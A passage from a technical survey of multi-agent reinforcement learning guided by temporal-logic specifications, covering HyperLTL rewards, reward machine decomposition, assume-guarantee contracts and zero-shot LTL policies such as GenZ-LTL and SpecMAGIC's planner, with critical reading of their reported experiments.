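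HyperLTL adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. *HYPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu et al., 2026) uses it to train teams whose members see only part of the environment. In one example, a medical drone must stay within a distance of 3 of a firefighting drone until the firefighting drone reaches a certain cell. Each drone has two possible paths, and three of the four combinations satisfy this condition. If the condition must hold for all firefighter paths and all medic paths, the score is therefore 0.75. If each firefighter path needs only some medic path that satisfies the condition, the score is 1, because one medic path works with both firefighter paths.

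The score of 1 is useful only if the medic takes that path. HyPOLE therefore trains a network to predict the other agents' states from the medic's observations and feeds the prediction into the medic's policy. As in SLICR, the reward is the robustness of the run so far.

The largest gain came on the StarCraft map *corridor*, where six strong units face 24 weaker ones. The formula rewards the agents for holding a narrow passage and attacking from there. Agents trained with QMIX, a standard learning method, won about 60% of battles with this formula and less than 5% with the usual reward. On another map, in a version with noisy observations and random starts, agents trained with HyPOLE won up to 25% of battles, while agents trained by the same methods with the usual rewards won none.

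These results are good evidence that a formula can convey a useful tactic, but not that hyperproperties were needed. The *corridor* formula has only "for all" quantifiers, and the agents' traces come from the same battle, so an ordinary LTL formula with indexed propositions could state the same condition on the team's trace. The formula also included a hint about the passage that the usual reward lacked.

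The ∀∃ experiments are more relevant. In a simulated wildfire on an 8 × 8 grid, one learning method converged after 500,000 steps with a ∀∃ formula and after 800,000 with the ∀∀ version. ∀∃ formulas also improved results on a StarCraft map where a medical unit has to respond to the rest of its team. But the ∀∃ agents had the extra prediction network. Giving the ∀∀ agents the same network would show how much the quantifier itself contributes.

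### The cost of greater expressive power

Checking properties of strategies can take an extremely long time. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) proves that a program can always decide whether a finite game satisfies a Strategy Logic formula, but that the problem is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2016) note in *Reasoning about Strategies* that no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether some game satisfies it.

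Both papers therefore study a smaller language, One-Goal Strategy Logic, in which each block of quantifiers has a single temporal goal. In this language, both problems take at most doubly exponential time, no worse than for ATL*. That bound is still very high, since 2^(2^n) rises from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 18 billion billion at n = 6.

SLICR's formulas fall within this smaller language, since they bind each agent to one strategy and allow at most one change between ∃ and ∀. Rafieioskouei and colleagues point out that Strategy Logic can express the existence of a Nash equilibrium with one such change. But the equilibrium formula above compares three pairings of strategies, so SLICR's syntax can't express it.

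The complexity of rational verification depends on the agents' goals. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) considers agents that maximise a long-run average reward. To find an equilibrium that satisfies an LTL formula, its algorithm removes moves that would let an agent profit by deviating. It then searches for a path that satisfies the formula and gives each agent at least the reward it could guarantee itself if the others punished it. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with polynomial memory, although the known algorithms may take exponential time.

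SLICR and HyPOLE avoid these computations by learning from samples, but they give up the guarantee. SLICR's proof that training maximises the satisfaction probability assumes that the observations fully reveal the opponents' strategies and that the rewards rank policies in the same order as the satisfaction probability. The ship and the pirate violate the first assumption, and a reward designer would need to prove the second.

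The formulas are also harder to write. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues removed the part of a HyperLTL formula that encouraged agents to shoot at enemies, the win rate fell almost to zero. They say HyPOLE's main limitation is that precise specifications are difficult to write, and they recommend ordinary rewards when the agents' goals are independent.

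## Dividing one team formula among agents

A team can train on a single formula, but every agent then receives the same reward regardless of what it contributed. Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, give the example of an agent that stands still while its two teammates do all the work. It earns the full reward and so learns to keep standing still. Giving each agent its own part of the task avoids this, provided that completing all the parts completes the whole task.

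### When a formula splits exactly

A conjunction of local formulas, such as F(b0 ∧ F g0) ∧ F m1, splits without loss: each robot takes its own half.

For other formulas, the recombination test used earlier for a response rule helps. If robot 0's labels from one satisfying trace and robot 1's labels from another can form a violating trace, the formula does not split. F(b0 ∧ b1) fails this test:

| Trace | Step 0 | Step 1 | F(b0 ∧ b1) |
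|---|---|---|---|
| First | b0, b1 | none | holds |
| Second | none | b0, b1 | holds |
| Robot 0 from the first, robot 1 from the second | b0 | b1 | fails |

Suppose the conjunction of two local formulas, φ0 and φ1, were equivalent to F(b0 ∧ b1). Robot 0's labels in the first trace would satisfy φ0, and robot 1's labels in the second would satisfy φ1. The trace combining these labels would then satisfy both formulas, although the robots never meet in it, so no such pair of formulas exists. F b0 ∨ F b1 can't be split this way either. If only robot 0 visits blue in one trace and only robot 1 does in another, combining robot 1's labels from the former with robot 0's from the latter gives a trace in which neither robot visits blue.

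A formula can pass the test even if its local parts cannot all be written in LTL. Consider b1 ∧ G(b1 ↔ X ¬b1) ∧ G(b1 → b0), where ↔ means "if and only if". Robot 1 must be in blue at exactly the even-numbered steps, and robot 0 must be in blue at those steps but may also be there at others. Robot 1 has only one acceptable behavior, which is compatible with every acceptable behavior of robot 0, so the traces recombine freely. But robot 0's part is "b0 at every even-numbered step", the earlier example of a condition that an automaton can capture and LTL cannot. This is one reason to divide automata instead of formulas.

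If a formula doesn't split, a designer can use stricter local formulas. FG b0 ∧ FG b1 implies F(b0 ∧ b1), but it requires both robots to eventually stay in blue forever. For F b0 ∨ F b1, the designer can pick robot 0 and give it F b0.

The other solution is a shared signal. Let the proposition *meet* be true whenever both robots are in blue, and let both robots observe it. Each robot's task is then F meet. This rules out the bad combination in the table, because *meet* is true at step 0 in the first trace and at step 1 in the second, and both robots observe the same value at each step. Zhang and colleagues rely on such a signal for their shared requests, assuming that the robots responsible for a request can communicate once they are at the same vertex.

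### Reward machines and their projection

In *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Xu and colleagues (2020) built shared signals into a reward machine for the whole team. The machine is a tuple ⟨U, u_I, Σ, δ, σ⟩, where U is a finite set of states, u_I is the initial state, Σ is a set of events, δ gives the next state for a state and an event, and σ gives the reward for each transition. They consider tasks that end, so σ is 1 for a transition into a final state and 0 for every other transition.

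The machine reads one event at a time, whereas the automata of earlier sections read a set of propositions. If several events happen in the same step, the machine reads them in arbitrary order, so a task that depends on things happening at the same time needs a single event to represent this, such as *meet*. An event without a transition from the current state has no effect.

Suppose the robots must meet in blue, after which robot 0 must visit green and robot 1 must visit yellow, in either order. If the zones are separate, the formula is F(b0 ∧ b1 ∧ F g0 ∧ F y1). The team's machine has five states:

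| State | meet | g0 | y1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: not yet met | u₁ | – | – |
| u₁: met | – | u₂ | u₃ |
| u₂: met, green done | – | – | u₄ |
| u₃: met, yellow done | – | u₄ | – |
| u₄: finished | – | – | – |

The designer gives each robot a local event set, which contains the events that it can observe. Here robot 0 gets {meet, g0} and robot 1 gets {meet, y1}. *Meet* is a shared event because it is in both sets. The projection of the team's machine onto robot 0's set takes three steps:

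1. Merge any two states linked by an event that robot 0 does not observe. The event y1 links u₁ to u₃ and u₂ to u₄, so the merged states are {u₀}, {u₁, u₃} and {u₂, u₄}.
2. If an event that robot 0 does observe leads from one merged state to two different ones, merge those two as well. This is unnecessary here, since g0 leads from {u₁, u₃} only to {u₂, u₄}.
3. Keep the transitions for robot 0's own events. A merged state is final if it contains a final state of the team's machine.

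The result is a three-state machine for "meet, then green". Robot 0 finishes in {u₂, u₄} even if robot 1 has not reached yellow yet. The same procedure gives robot 1 a machine for "meet, then yellow".

Robots that act together must synchronise on shared events. A robot that might be in a meeting checks with the other robot before updating its machine, so either both machines move or neither does. In practice, each robot uses information about its own position and gets the rest from a short message.

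### When local success implies team success

Projecting onto some event sets loses part of the task. If robot 1 observes only y1, the projection also merges the states before and after the meeting, and robot 1's local task becomes "visit yellow". The sequence y1, meet, g0 then completes both local tasks but not the team's task, because robot 1 went to yellow before the meeting and never returned.

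To rule this out, Neary and colleagues use the parallel composition of the local machines, which runs them side by side and whose states are combinations of local states. Two machines are bisimilar if each can match every transition and reward of the other at every stage. Neary and colleagues prove that if the composition is bisimilar to the team's machine, a sequence of events completes the team's task if and only if each agent's view of the sequence completes that agent's local task.

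In the example, the two local machines have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states. Only five can occur, and they correspond to u₀ through u₄, so the condition holds. If robot 1's set lacks *meet*, the composition also has a state in which yellow is done and the robots have not met. The team's machine has no matching state, so the condition fails.

A program can check the condition by building the composition and comparing the machines. If the check fails, the designer can add events to the local sets and try again. The checking time grows with the number of states, which can be large. Ten robots that meet and then go to separate zones have 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of local states, of which 1,025 can occur.

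The result also depends on how the composition treats shared events. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) contains a looser definition, in which a shared event moves one machine alone if the other has no transition for it. Suppose robot 1 also has to visit magenta before the meeting. Under the looser definition, robot 0 could count an early encounter in blue as the meeting, while robot 1 could count a later one. If both machines must move together, neither robot can count the early encounter.

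The theorem concerns sequences of events. To apply it to moving robots, Neary and colleagues require that each robot's own labelling function output at most one event per step, and that a shared event occur exactly when the functions of all the robots involved output it. They also assume that robots cannot affect each other's movements.

Under these conditions, the individual probabilities of success limit the team's probability V:

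max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}

If two robots complete their parts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the team completes its task with a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. The lower limit soon becomes useless as the team grows. It is only 0.5 for ten robots that each succeed with probability 0.95, and 0 for ten robots at 0.9. Each Vᵢ is also the probability that a robot succeeds while acting with its actual teammates, so a success rate from training alone cannot replace it.

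Neary and colleagues nevertheless use the local machines to train each agent alone. When an agent is in a position to take part in a shared event, it receives a simulated confirmation with probability 0.3. Training this way keeps the other agents' changing behavior from affecting its learning.

The tests used a 10 × 10 grid, with ten training runs per task. When two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals, the method learned more than ten times as fast as a central learner, though a hierarchical method with independent learners did slightly better. With ten agents, the baselines did not learn the task within the training limit, but agents using the projected machines did.

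The third task had three agents and coloured buttons that opened the way for other agents. The team's machine has eight states, but the first agent's has only four, because it represents the other two agents' coordination at the red button as a single waiting state. The agents learned to finish in 20 fewer steps than the hierarchical learners. Neary and colleagues did not run the central learner on this task because its table would have needed about two billion values.

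### Choosing among valid divisions

A task can have many valid divisions. In a 2023 paper, Sophia Smith, Cyrus Neary and Ufuk Topcu automated the search for good ones with a method that Shah and colleagues call ATAD. It generates valid divisions and gives higher scores to those with few events per agent and event sets of similar size. A designer can require or forbid particular events for an agent, and can supply a utility for each assignment. But ATAD does not use experience from the environment, and it often finds several divisions with the same top score.

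Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with three robots. Two of them must meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. A hazardous area around part of the route has room for only one robot, but nobody knows this in advance. If robot 3 has to visit the yellow station and robot 2 the red one, robot 3 may finish its part inside the area and stay there. Robot 2 then can't get in, so the team fails even though the division is valid.

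The LOTaD method starts with the ten divisions that ATAD scores highest and learns which one works best. At the start of each episode, it picks a division by the upper confidence bound rule, which favors divisions that have earned high rewards or that the team has rarely tried. All the agents share one neural network. Its inputs include an agent's observation, the chosen division, the agent's progress on its own part, and the team's progress on the whole task. Practice under one division therefore helps with others. For example, a robot that has learned to reach headquarters can use that skill in a longer subtask.

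The team's progress is included to prevent blocking. Each agent earns a small extra reward when the whole team succeeds, so robot 3 has a reason to leave the hazardous area. The drawback is that every agent must receive the same reports of events during the run.

Shah and colleagues compared LOTaD with ATAD, which fixes one division before training, and with a monolithic baseline that gives every agent the whole task. The five tests were the repair task, two button tasks and two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked, with five training runs each. LOTaD earned the highest reward in all five tests, and the monolithic baseline earned the lowest. In one kitchen, one agent put the onions in the pot while the other fetched a plate and waited nearby.

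The learning curves probably overstate LOTaD's advantage, because each point shows the best reward among its ten candidates, while ATAD is scored on the one it picked. A test that removed the information about team progress is more convincing. Without it, LOTaD largely failed at the repair task and learned more slowly in a cramped kitchen where the agents could block each other. Removing the information made little difference in environments without such interference.

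LOTaD cannot find a good division if none is among its candidates, and it spends too long exploring when there are very many candidates. It also learns the division for one fixed task. SpecMAGIC's planner and ACC-MARL, a method for tasks given as automata, instead assign work when a team receives a new task.

### Generating the team's machine

The methods above require someone to write the team's reward machine. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, generate the machine from a goal in a fragment of alternating-time temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment. The model lists the high-level actions, their effects and the propositions each agent can observe. The program MCMAS then searches for a team strategy that achieves the goal. The strategy must be uniform, meaning that each agent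 does the same thing in states it cannot tell apart.

The method turns the steps of the strategy into the team's machine, then builds each agent's own machine by merging the states that the agent cannot tell apart. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agents' machines together give the same rewards as the team's machine, so the designer does not need to check bisimilarity. The proof covers only the event sequences that the chosen strategy can produce.

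For the button task, the formula is just "true until an agent reaches the goal". The designer specifies the order of the buttons in the abstract model instead. Every high-level action in the model must also be achievable in the real environment from any state that matches the action's starting point.

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, 3 agents | Hand-written machines | Similar learning speed |
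| Meeting, 10 agents | Hand-written machines | Similar learning speed |
| Meeting, 25 agents | A test of scaling | The team learned the task, but MCMAS needed 23 hours to find a strategy |
| Office deliveries, 1 agent | Hand-written machine | Faster with ordinary Q-learning, slower with an algorithm that exploits the machine's structure |
| WaterWorld, 2 pursuers and 3 targets | Central learner without a machine | The team learned both tasks, and the baseline never completed either |

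The office result shows a drawback of building the machine from one strategy. The generated machine requires the agent to collect the mail before the coffee, even when the coffee is closer, whereas the hand-written machine accepts either order.

In WaterWorld, the pursuers move continuously in a plane. In the simpler task, each catches one target, and then both must touch the third at the same time. The agents with local machines trained for 10 million steps each, and the central learner trained for 20 million. The central learner received the same rewards but not the machine's record of progress, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of dividing the task from the benefit of remembering which steps are done.

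This fragment of the logic allows only one temporal operator per goal, so it cannot express recurrence. *Decomposing Temporal Equilibrium Strategy for Coordinated Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Si and colleagues, 2024) starts from LTL instead, with a formula for each agent and one for the system. In its example, three agents must each return to a certain place infinitely often, and some moves are possible only after another agent has reached its own destination. The method computes an equilibrium strategy and divides it into local reward machines. Zhu and colleagues consider the bisimilarity condition too strict for many real applications, so they use forward simulation, in which one machine must match the other's transitions but not the reverse. They prove that the division preserves the equilibrium.

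### Promises that depend on other agents

A local task often makes sense only if the other agents do their parts. An assume-guarantee contract makes this dependence explicit. The agent guarantees G as long as its assumption A about the others holds. In LTL, the simplest form is A → G.

Assume-guarantee contracts can be circular. Suppose robot 0 guarantees F b0 on the assumption F y1, and robot 1 guarantees F y1 on the assumption F b0. If both robots stay on open floor forever, neither assumption holds, so both robots keep their contracts even though F b0 ∧ F y1 is false.

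Circular promises can work for safety conditions if each depends only on the past. Suppose robot 0 promises that, at every step, if robot 1 has stayed out of magenta at all earlier steps, robot 0 will stay out of yellow. Robot 1 makes the same promise with the robots and colors swapped. At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so both must comply. This makes both assumptions true at step 1, so both must comply again, and so on forever. If each assumption also covered the present step, both robots could enter their forbidden zones at the same moment without breaking either promise.

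### Contracts for teams with different abilities

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, use contracts to divide work among agents with different abilities. A contract is a tuple (X, A, t, p, μ):

- X is the set of events that the contract covers.
- A is an automaton that tracks progress on them.
- t gives a time limit for each event.
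- p gives the probability with which each event must succeed within its limit.
- μ gives the probabilities for which event the team attempts next.

An implementation consists of agents and their policies. It satisfies the contract if it follows μ in choosing the next event and meets every required probability even from the worst permitted starting state. This assumes that the agent starts in one of the permitted states and that agents not involved in the current event stay idle and do not interfere.

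Two contracts can be combined if they share no events. The combined contract takes the union of their events, time limits, probabilities and choice rules, and the parallel composition of their automata. If one implementation satisfies the first contract and another satisfies the second, the two together satisfy the combined contract, provided their assignments of agents are compatible. Assignments are incompatible if, for example, they require one agent to hold down two distant buttons at once. The proof is short because every requirement concerns a single event.

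The contracts also need automata that together specify the team's task. Klukas and Neary avoid the search for event sets by treating each transition of the team's automaton as a separate event. Each event has a three-state automaton that records whether the event may still become necessary ("armed"), is possible now ("active") or can no longer be necessary ("resolved").

The meeting task has five transitions, so it has five such automata. One is for the visit to yellow that follows a visit to green. This event is armed in u₀ and u₁, active in u₂ and resolved in u₃ and u₄. An agent responsible for it doesn't need information about the meeting, because the meeting leaves the event armed. The agent only needs to know whether green or yellow was visited first.

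Klukas and Neary prove that the parallel composition of these automata has the same structure as the original if there is a single final state that the team can reach from every other state. An automaton with a "failed" state, such as the one for (¬m1) U g0, does not meet this condition.

The method has no special rule for circular promises because they cannot arise. The team attempts one event at a time while the agents not involved stay idle, so each promise depends only on what has already happened. If each of three consecutive events succeeds with probability at least 0.98 from the worst starting state, all three succeed with probability at least 0.98³, or about 0.94.

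The drawback is that agents cannot work in parallel. The team can still satisfy F(b0 ∧ b1), because robot 0 can go to blue and stay there until robot 1 joins it. But the team cannot satisfy ¬(b0 ∨ b1) U (b0 ∧ b1) if each event belongs to one robot, because whichever robot goes first enters blue alone. The framework allows several agents to share an event, though the training algorithm does not use this yet.

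That algorithm, IHA-MARL, repeatedly assigns events to agents, trains the weakest policies and measures their success rates. Klukas and Neary demonstrate it with a king, a knight and a rook that move as in chess and open gates by standing on pressure plates. After about 940,000 training steps, the king's policy for the first plate succeeded in 1% of tests, so the algorithm sent the team along another route and later gave two events to the knight. By 2.75 million steps, every event on the route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%. These results come from a single training run, which ended with one successful demonstration.

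In three benchmarks with five training runs each, IHA-MARL reached a final success rate of 100%, while the reliability of LOTaD, ATAD and the monolithic baseline varied. Some of its episodes took longer, as one would expect when agents take turns. Klukas and Neary also measured computing time in short trials:

| Benchmark | IHA-MARL | The three baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 1.1 s | 10.2–10.8 s |
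| Four Buttons | 1.9 s | 14.1–15.7 s |
| Asymmetric Advantages (a kitchen) | 132 s | 1,369–1,447 s |

Much of this difference may come from something other than contracts. IHA-MARL stores its policies in tables, while the baselines train neural networks. Klukas and Neary also timed each method over a nominal number of training steps, which the methods count differently. To measure success rates, they tested IHA-MARL with each policy's best action but let the baselines sample actions from their policies, which can lower the baselines' scores.

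The choice of benchmarks also suits the method. All three come from Shah and colleagues' tests, but the comparison omits the repair task and the cramped kitchen, the two environments where agents obstruct each other. An idle robot in the hazardous area would violate the assumption the contracts depend on.

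## Carrying out formulas not seen in training

LOTaD and IHA-MARL each learn one task, so a new task requires new training. Other methods train robots on small pieces of tasks. When a user supplies a new formula, a program breaks it into pieces the robots have already practised. Researchers call this zero-shot generalization because the robots do not train on the new formula itself.

### Reach-avoid subtasks

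A program uses the formula's Büchi automaton to split the formula into reach-avoid subtasks, each with one condition to make true and a set of conditions to keep false until then. In a given automaton state, a label is a reach condition if it moves the automaton one step along an accepting run, and an avoid condition if it causes a move that lies on no accepting run.

Take robot 0's half of an earlier formula, ¬(m0 ∨ y0) U (b0 ∧ F g0). If the zones are separate, it yields two subtasks:

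| Automaton state | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for blue | b0 | m0, y0 |
| Waiting for green | g0 | nothing |

An endless task gives a repeating list. For GF b0 ∧ GF g0 ∧ G ¬y0, the robot alternates between "reach blue, avoid yellow" and "reach green, avoid yellow".

Four colours allow infinitely many formulas but only 4 × 2³ = 32 subtasks, if each subtask is to reach one colour while avoiding any subset of the other three. A robot that has mastered all 32 can attempt any formula that breaks into them. Long formulas are still harder than short ones because errors accumulate.

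### GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL

These three methods were all built for single robots, and they differ mainly in how much of the task the policy receives as input.

GCRL-LTL, which Wenjie Qiu, Wensen Mao and He Zhu published in 2023, treats the automaton as a graph with learned weights and searches it for a promising path. Its policy then pursues the reach conditions on that path one at a time. DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate published in 2025, gives the policy the whole sequence of remaining subtasks. A second network, the critic, estimates how feasible each sequence is, and the robot follows the one with the highest estimate.

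GenZ-LTL, the method of *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the policy only the current subtask. Guo and colleagues treat the avoid conditions as hard constraints, since a single violation can make the formula impossible to satisfy. The other two methods use a threshold to decide when an action is too risky, and a suitable threshold can vary from formula to formula. GenZ-LTL also has a timeout. If the robot takes much longer on a subtask than it ever needed in training, it switches to another subtask that would also advance the automaton.

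GenZ-LTL also simplifies the robot's observations. The robot has a separate LiDAR scan for each colour. GenZ-LTL gives the policy the scan for the colour to reach and merges the scans for all the colours to avoid into one, keeping the shortest distance in each direction. "Reach blue, avoid yellow" and "reach green, avoid magenta" then become the same task for the policy, so training on one also trains it for the other.

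Methods that handle one subtask at a time are short-sighted. *Jaxolotl* demonstrates this with a robot that must choose between two one-way conveyor belts. Both belts lead past the early goals, but only one leads to the last goal. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded half the time, as they would if they always took the same belt. Methods whose policies receive the whole task generally kept a high success rate, even with 32 goals in a row. In a version of the coloured floor where entering a purple zone removes all the green ones, DeepLTL succeeded 84% of the time and GenZ-LTL 70%.

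The order is reversed on ordinary tasks. In the same benchmark, with ten training runs per method, GenZ-LTL completed nearly all the finite tasks on the coloured floor, compared with 93% for GCRL-LTL and 92% for DeepLTL. Part of its advantage comes from the merged scans, without which its success rate was 96%. Someone has to design these by hand for each kind of sensor.

### Newer encodings of the automaton

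DeepLTL has to build the entire automaton and list its accepting paths before the robot can move, which takes too long for large automata. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative called SemLTL. Its translation labels every automaton state with LTL formulas describing what remains to be done. The program can therefore compute each state when the robot reaches it, and the policy receives numerical features of those formulas as a description of the state.

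One feature is "trueness", a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. The program replaces each temporal subformula with a true-or-false variable and finds the fraction of assignments that make the result true. F b0 ∧ FG y0 becomes a conjunction of two variables, which is true for one assignment in four, so its trueness is 0.25. After a visit to blue, only FG y0 remains, with trueness 0.5, and this increase indicates that blue is worth visiting. Trueness ignores how the subformulas interact, so F b0 ∧ G ¬b0 also scores 0.25, although it is unsatisfiable. Other features record which propositions will matter after the next one, so that the policy can look ahead.

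Abate and colleagues tested SemLTL and DeepLTL in a grid world with letters, on tasks whose automata had 1,072 states on average. SemLTL built about seven of those states per run and succeeded 91% of the time. DeepLTL did not produce an action within ten minutes.

However, the features don't guarantee foresight. On the floor with the purple zones, *Jaxolotl* reports 68% for SemLTL, slightly below GenZ-LTL. StructLTL, which describes the task to the policy as a sequence of Boolean formulas, did best there, at 93%. All these results are for single robots, and a team's automaton is usually much larger than one robot's.

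### Two robots with policies trained alone

SpecRLBench, released in April 2026, contains 19 variants of its environments, including letter grids, coloured floors and a robot arm. Its default reward is zero, so that each method can define its own. For finite tasks, the benchmark uses these measures:

- The success rate is the share of runs that satisfy the formula.
- The violation rate is the share of runs that make it impossible to satisfy.
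- The remaining runs reach the time limit undecided.

For endless tasks, the average number of visits to accepting states replaces the success rate. This average is roughly the number of completed rounds. It covers only runs without a violation, so a method that often causes violations can still have a high average if its few remaining runs go well.

For the multi-agent test, Guo and colleagues ran two robots together, using policies trained on single robots. As described earlier, the robots followed the shortest path through the formula's automaton under a central coordinator, and collisions didn't count. Each robot received its own part of every label on the path. The table shows success and violation rates in percent.

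| Goals | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60 / 15 | 63 / 19 | 80 / 6 |
| Cooperative | 44 / 4 | 51 / 2 | 69 / 1 |
| Mixed | 63 / 9 | 57 / 17 | 80 / 5 |

GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time on familiar single-robot formulas on the same floor, so two robots with independent goals that don't affect each other should both succeed about 96% of the time. The formulas are not the same, but the drop to 80% is large, and most of the failures were timeouts.

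Choosing the shortest path may be the cause. In the independent formula quoted earlier, robot 0 must visit blue and then green, and robot 1 must visit magenta and then yellow. If the robots take these steps separately, the automaton makes four moves. It makes only two if the robots are in blue and magenta at the same time, and then in green and yellow at the same time. A planner that minimizes the number of moves could therefore force the robots to meet deadlines that are not in the formula.

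The next table gives the published results for endless tasks, as average accepting visits and violation rates.

| Goals | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 1,682 / 26% | 6,134 / 17% | 6,339 / 8% |
| Recurrence | 8.3 / 27% | 4.8 / 48% | 14.3 / 7% |
| Persistence | 4.6 / 25% | 9.1 / 36% | 29.3 / 6% |

The response and persistence rows are probably swapped. In the benchmark's single-robot results on the same floor, response tasks gave between 30 and 56 visits, while persistence tasks gave between 2,048 and 8,042. This gap is expected because the persistence score counts single steps in a zone, while each response round requires a drive across the floor. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, runs for endless tasks last ten times as long as in training. If SpecRLBench followed the same rule, its runs would last 10,000 steps, which would leave fewer than two steps for each of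 6,339 response rounds.

DeepLTL's violation rates suggest that whole rows moved, not just the counts. Its single-robot rates were 32% for response and 17% for persistence, while the team table lists 17% for response and 36% for persistence. All this is inferred from the numbers, and it makes little difference to the ranking because GenZ-LTL has the most visits and the fewest violations in every row.

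### ACC-MARL: policies that receive every robot's task

None of these policies was trained with teammates. ACC-MARL, which first appeared in November 2025, trains the team together. In the 2026 version, *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues), each agent has its own task, written as a deterministic finite automaton, and the team succeeds if it completes all the tasks. The tasks are independent, but agents often need each other's help because the test environments have doors that open only while an agent stands on a button.

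Each agent's policy receives the global state from that agent's point of view and an encoding of every agent's current automaton, so an agent can tell when a teammate needs a door held open. After each step, the program updates the automata and removes the completed parts. For example, "token 6, then token 8" becomes "token 8" once the agent has reached token 6.

A separate, pretrained network produces the encodings. Two automata receive the same encoding exactly when they describe the same task. The team earns a reward of 1 when all tasks are complete, and each agent gets a smaller, earlier signal for finishing its own task. This signal has the shaping form mentioned earlier, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ equals 1 once the agent's task is done, so it doesn't change which joint policies are best.

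Yalcinkaya and colleagues prove that, as the discount factor approaches 1, the highest value in this game approaches the highest possible probability of completing all the tasks. This requires the team to collect the reward only once, for instance because the episode ends on completion. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

The trained value functions can also help assign the tasks. At the start of an episode, the agents use them to estimate how well each possible assignment would go, add up their estimates and choose the assignment with the highest total. If the estimates are exact, no other assignment has a higher actual total. The number of assignments to compare grows quickly with the number of agents, from 24 for four agents to more than 3.6 million for ten.

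The tests used grid worlds with two or four agents. The training tasks had automata with at most five states, and some test tasks had up to ten.

- In the two-agent button world, the team completed 82% of tasks of the kind used in training and 52% of the larger ones.
- In the four-agent button world, it completed 74% of tasks of the kind used in training. On tasks that only require tokens in a certain order, it fell from 75% to 48% when the automata became larger.
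- Choosing the assignment by value made almost no difference in the button worlds, where the agents start in similar positions. In a two-agent world with separate rooms, it raised success on ordered tasks from 89% to 92%.

The pretrained encodings mainly helped larger teams. Without the encodings, success on the training class fell from 74% to 57% with four agents but rose slightly with two. The agents also learned to cooperate in ways that nobody had specified. For example, one agent with no task of its own opened a door so that its teammate could finish with one token instead of two.

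### SpecMAGIC's planner

ACC-MARL can't express a requirement such as "both robots in green at the same time", because each automaton belongs to a single agent. SpecMAGIC, from October 2026, handles such requirements with a central planner that decides which subtasks the robots should pursue. Each robot then acts on its own observations.

An earlier example for robots 1 and 2 shows how it works:

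(¬b1 U m1) ∧ (¬y2 U b2) ∧ (m1 Req b2) ∧ Sync[{1, 2}, g, 2]

The formula has four components: a task for each robot, a prerequisite and a headcount. Instead of building one automaton for all of them, the planner breaks up each component separately, which gives a set of candidate subtask sequences for each. Here every component has just one subtask to complete:

| Component | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
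| Robot 1's task | m1 | b1 |
| Robot 2's task | b2 | y2 |
| Prerequisite | b2 | m1 |
| Headcount | g1 and g2 together | nothing |

The planner grows a tree. Each node records, for every component, which candidate sequence the planner has chosen and how far along that sequence it is. At the root, the planner has not chosen any sequences. To extend the tree, it picks a random node and a random selection of unfinished components, then tries to complete the next subtask of each component at the same moment.

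The planner combines the selected reach conditions into a joint reach set. The joint avoid set contains the current avoid conditions of all the components, including those not selected, because breaking a rule makes the plan fail even if no agent is working on that component. If satisfying the joint reach set would also make an avoid condition true, the extension is incompatible, and the planner discards it and tries again.

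| Start from | Components selected | Joint reach set | Joint avoid set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Robot 1's task | m1 | b1, y2, m1 | Incompatible |
| Root | Robot 2's task, prerequisite | b2 | b1, y2, m1 | New node |
| New node | Robot 1's task | m1 | b1 | New node |
| Newest node | Headcount | g1, g2 | nothing | Plan complete |

The first attempt fails because m1 is in both sets. The finished plan sends robot 2 to blue, then robot 1 to magenta, then both to green. The robots could also start by meeting in green, but the planner returns the first plan it finds, without considering distances.

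During the run, the planner updates each component's automaton from the robots' labels and replans whenever an automaton changes state. In one published run with three robots, robot 0 reached yellow at step 102 and next had to visit green. A prerequisite kept it out of green until robot 1 had visited magenta, which it did at step 289. The formula also required two robots to be in magenta together, so robot 1 kept magenta as its target, and robot 2 joined it at step 349. Robot 0 reached green at step 358, and robot 2 made the last visit, to yellow, at step 471.

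### What the two theorems cover

Guo and colleagues prove that every plan the planner returns satisfies the global formula (soundness). They also prove that, if a suitable plan exists, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows (completeness).

Soundness applies only to the plan, so a robot that drifts into a forbidden zone violates the formula even if the plan was sound. The plan may also be impossible to carry out, because the compatibility check, like the satisfiability test described earlier, ignores the floor layout. For example, after robot 2 has been in blue, the check as described would also allow robot 1's task and the headcount to be completed together. The joint reach set would be m1, g1 and g2, which requires robot 1 to be in magenta and green at once.

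The completeness proof assumes that the set of candidate sequences is given and finite. Suppose robot 0's task is F(b0 ∨ g0), another component bans it from blue, and the candidate set contains only "reach blue". The planner will never find a plan, although robot 0 could go to green. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of attempts needed. If the planner stops after its maximum number of attempts, the user can't tell whether the task is impossible or more attempts might have found a plan.

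### Results with three robots

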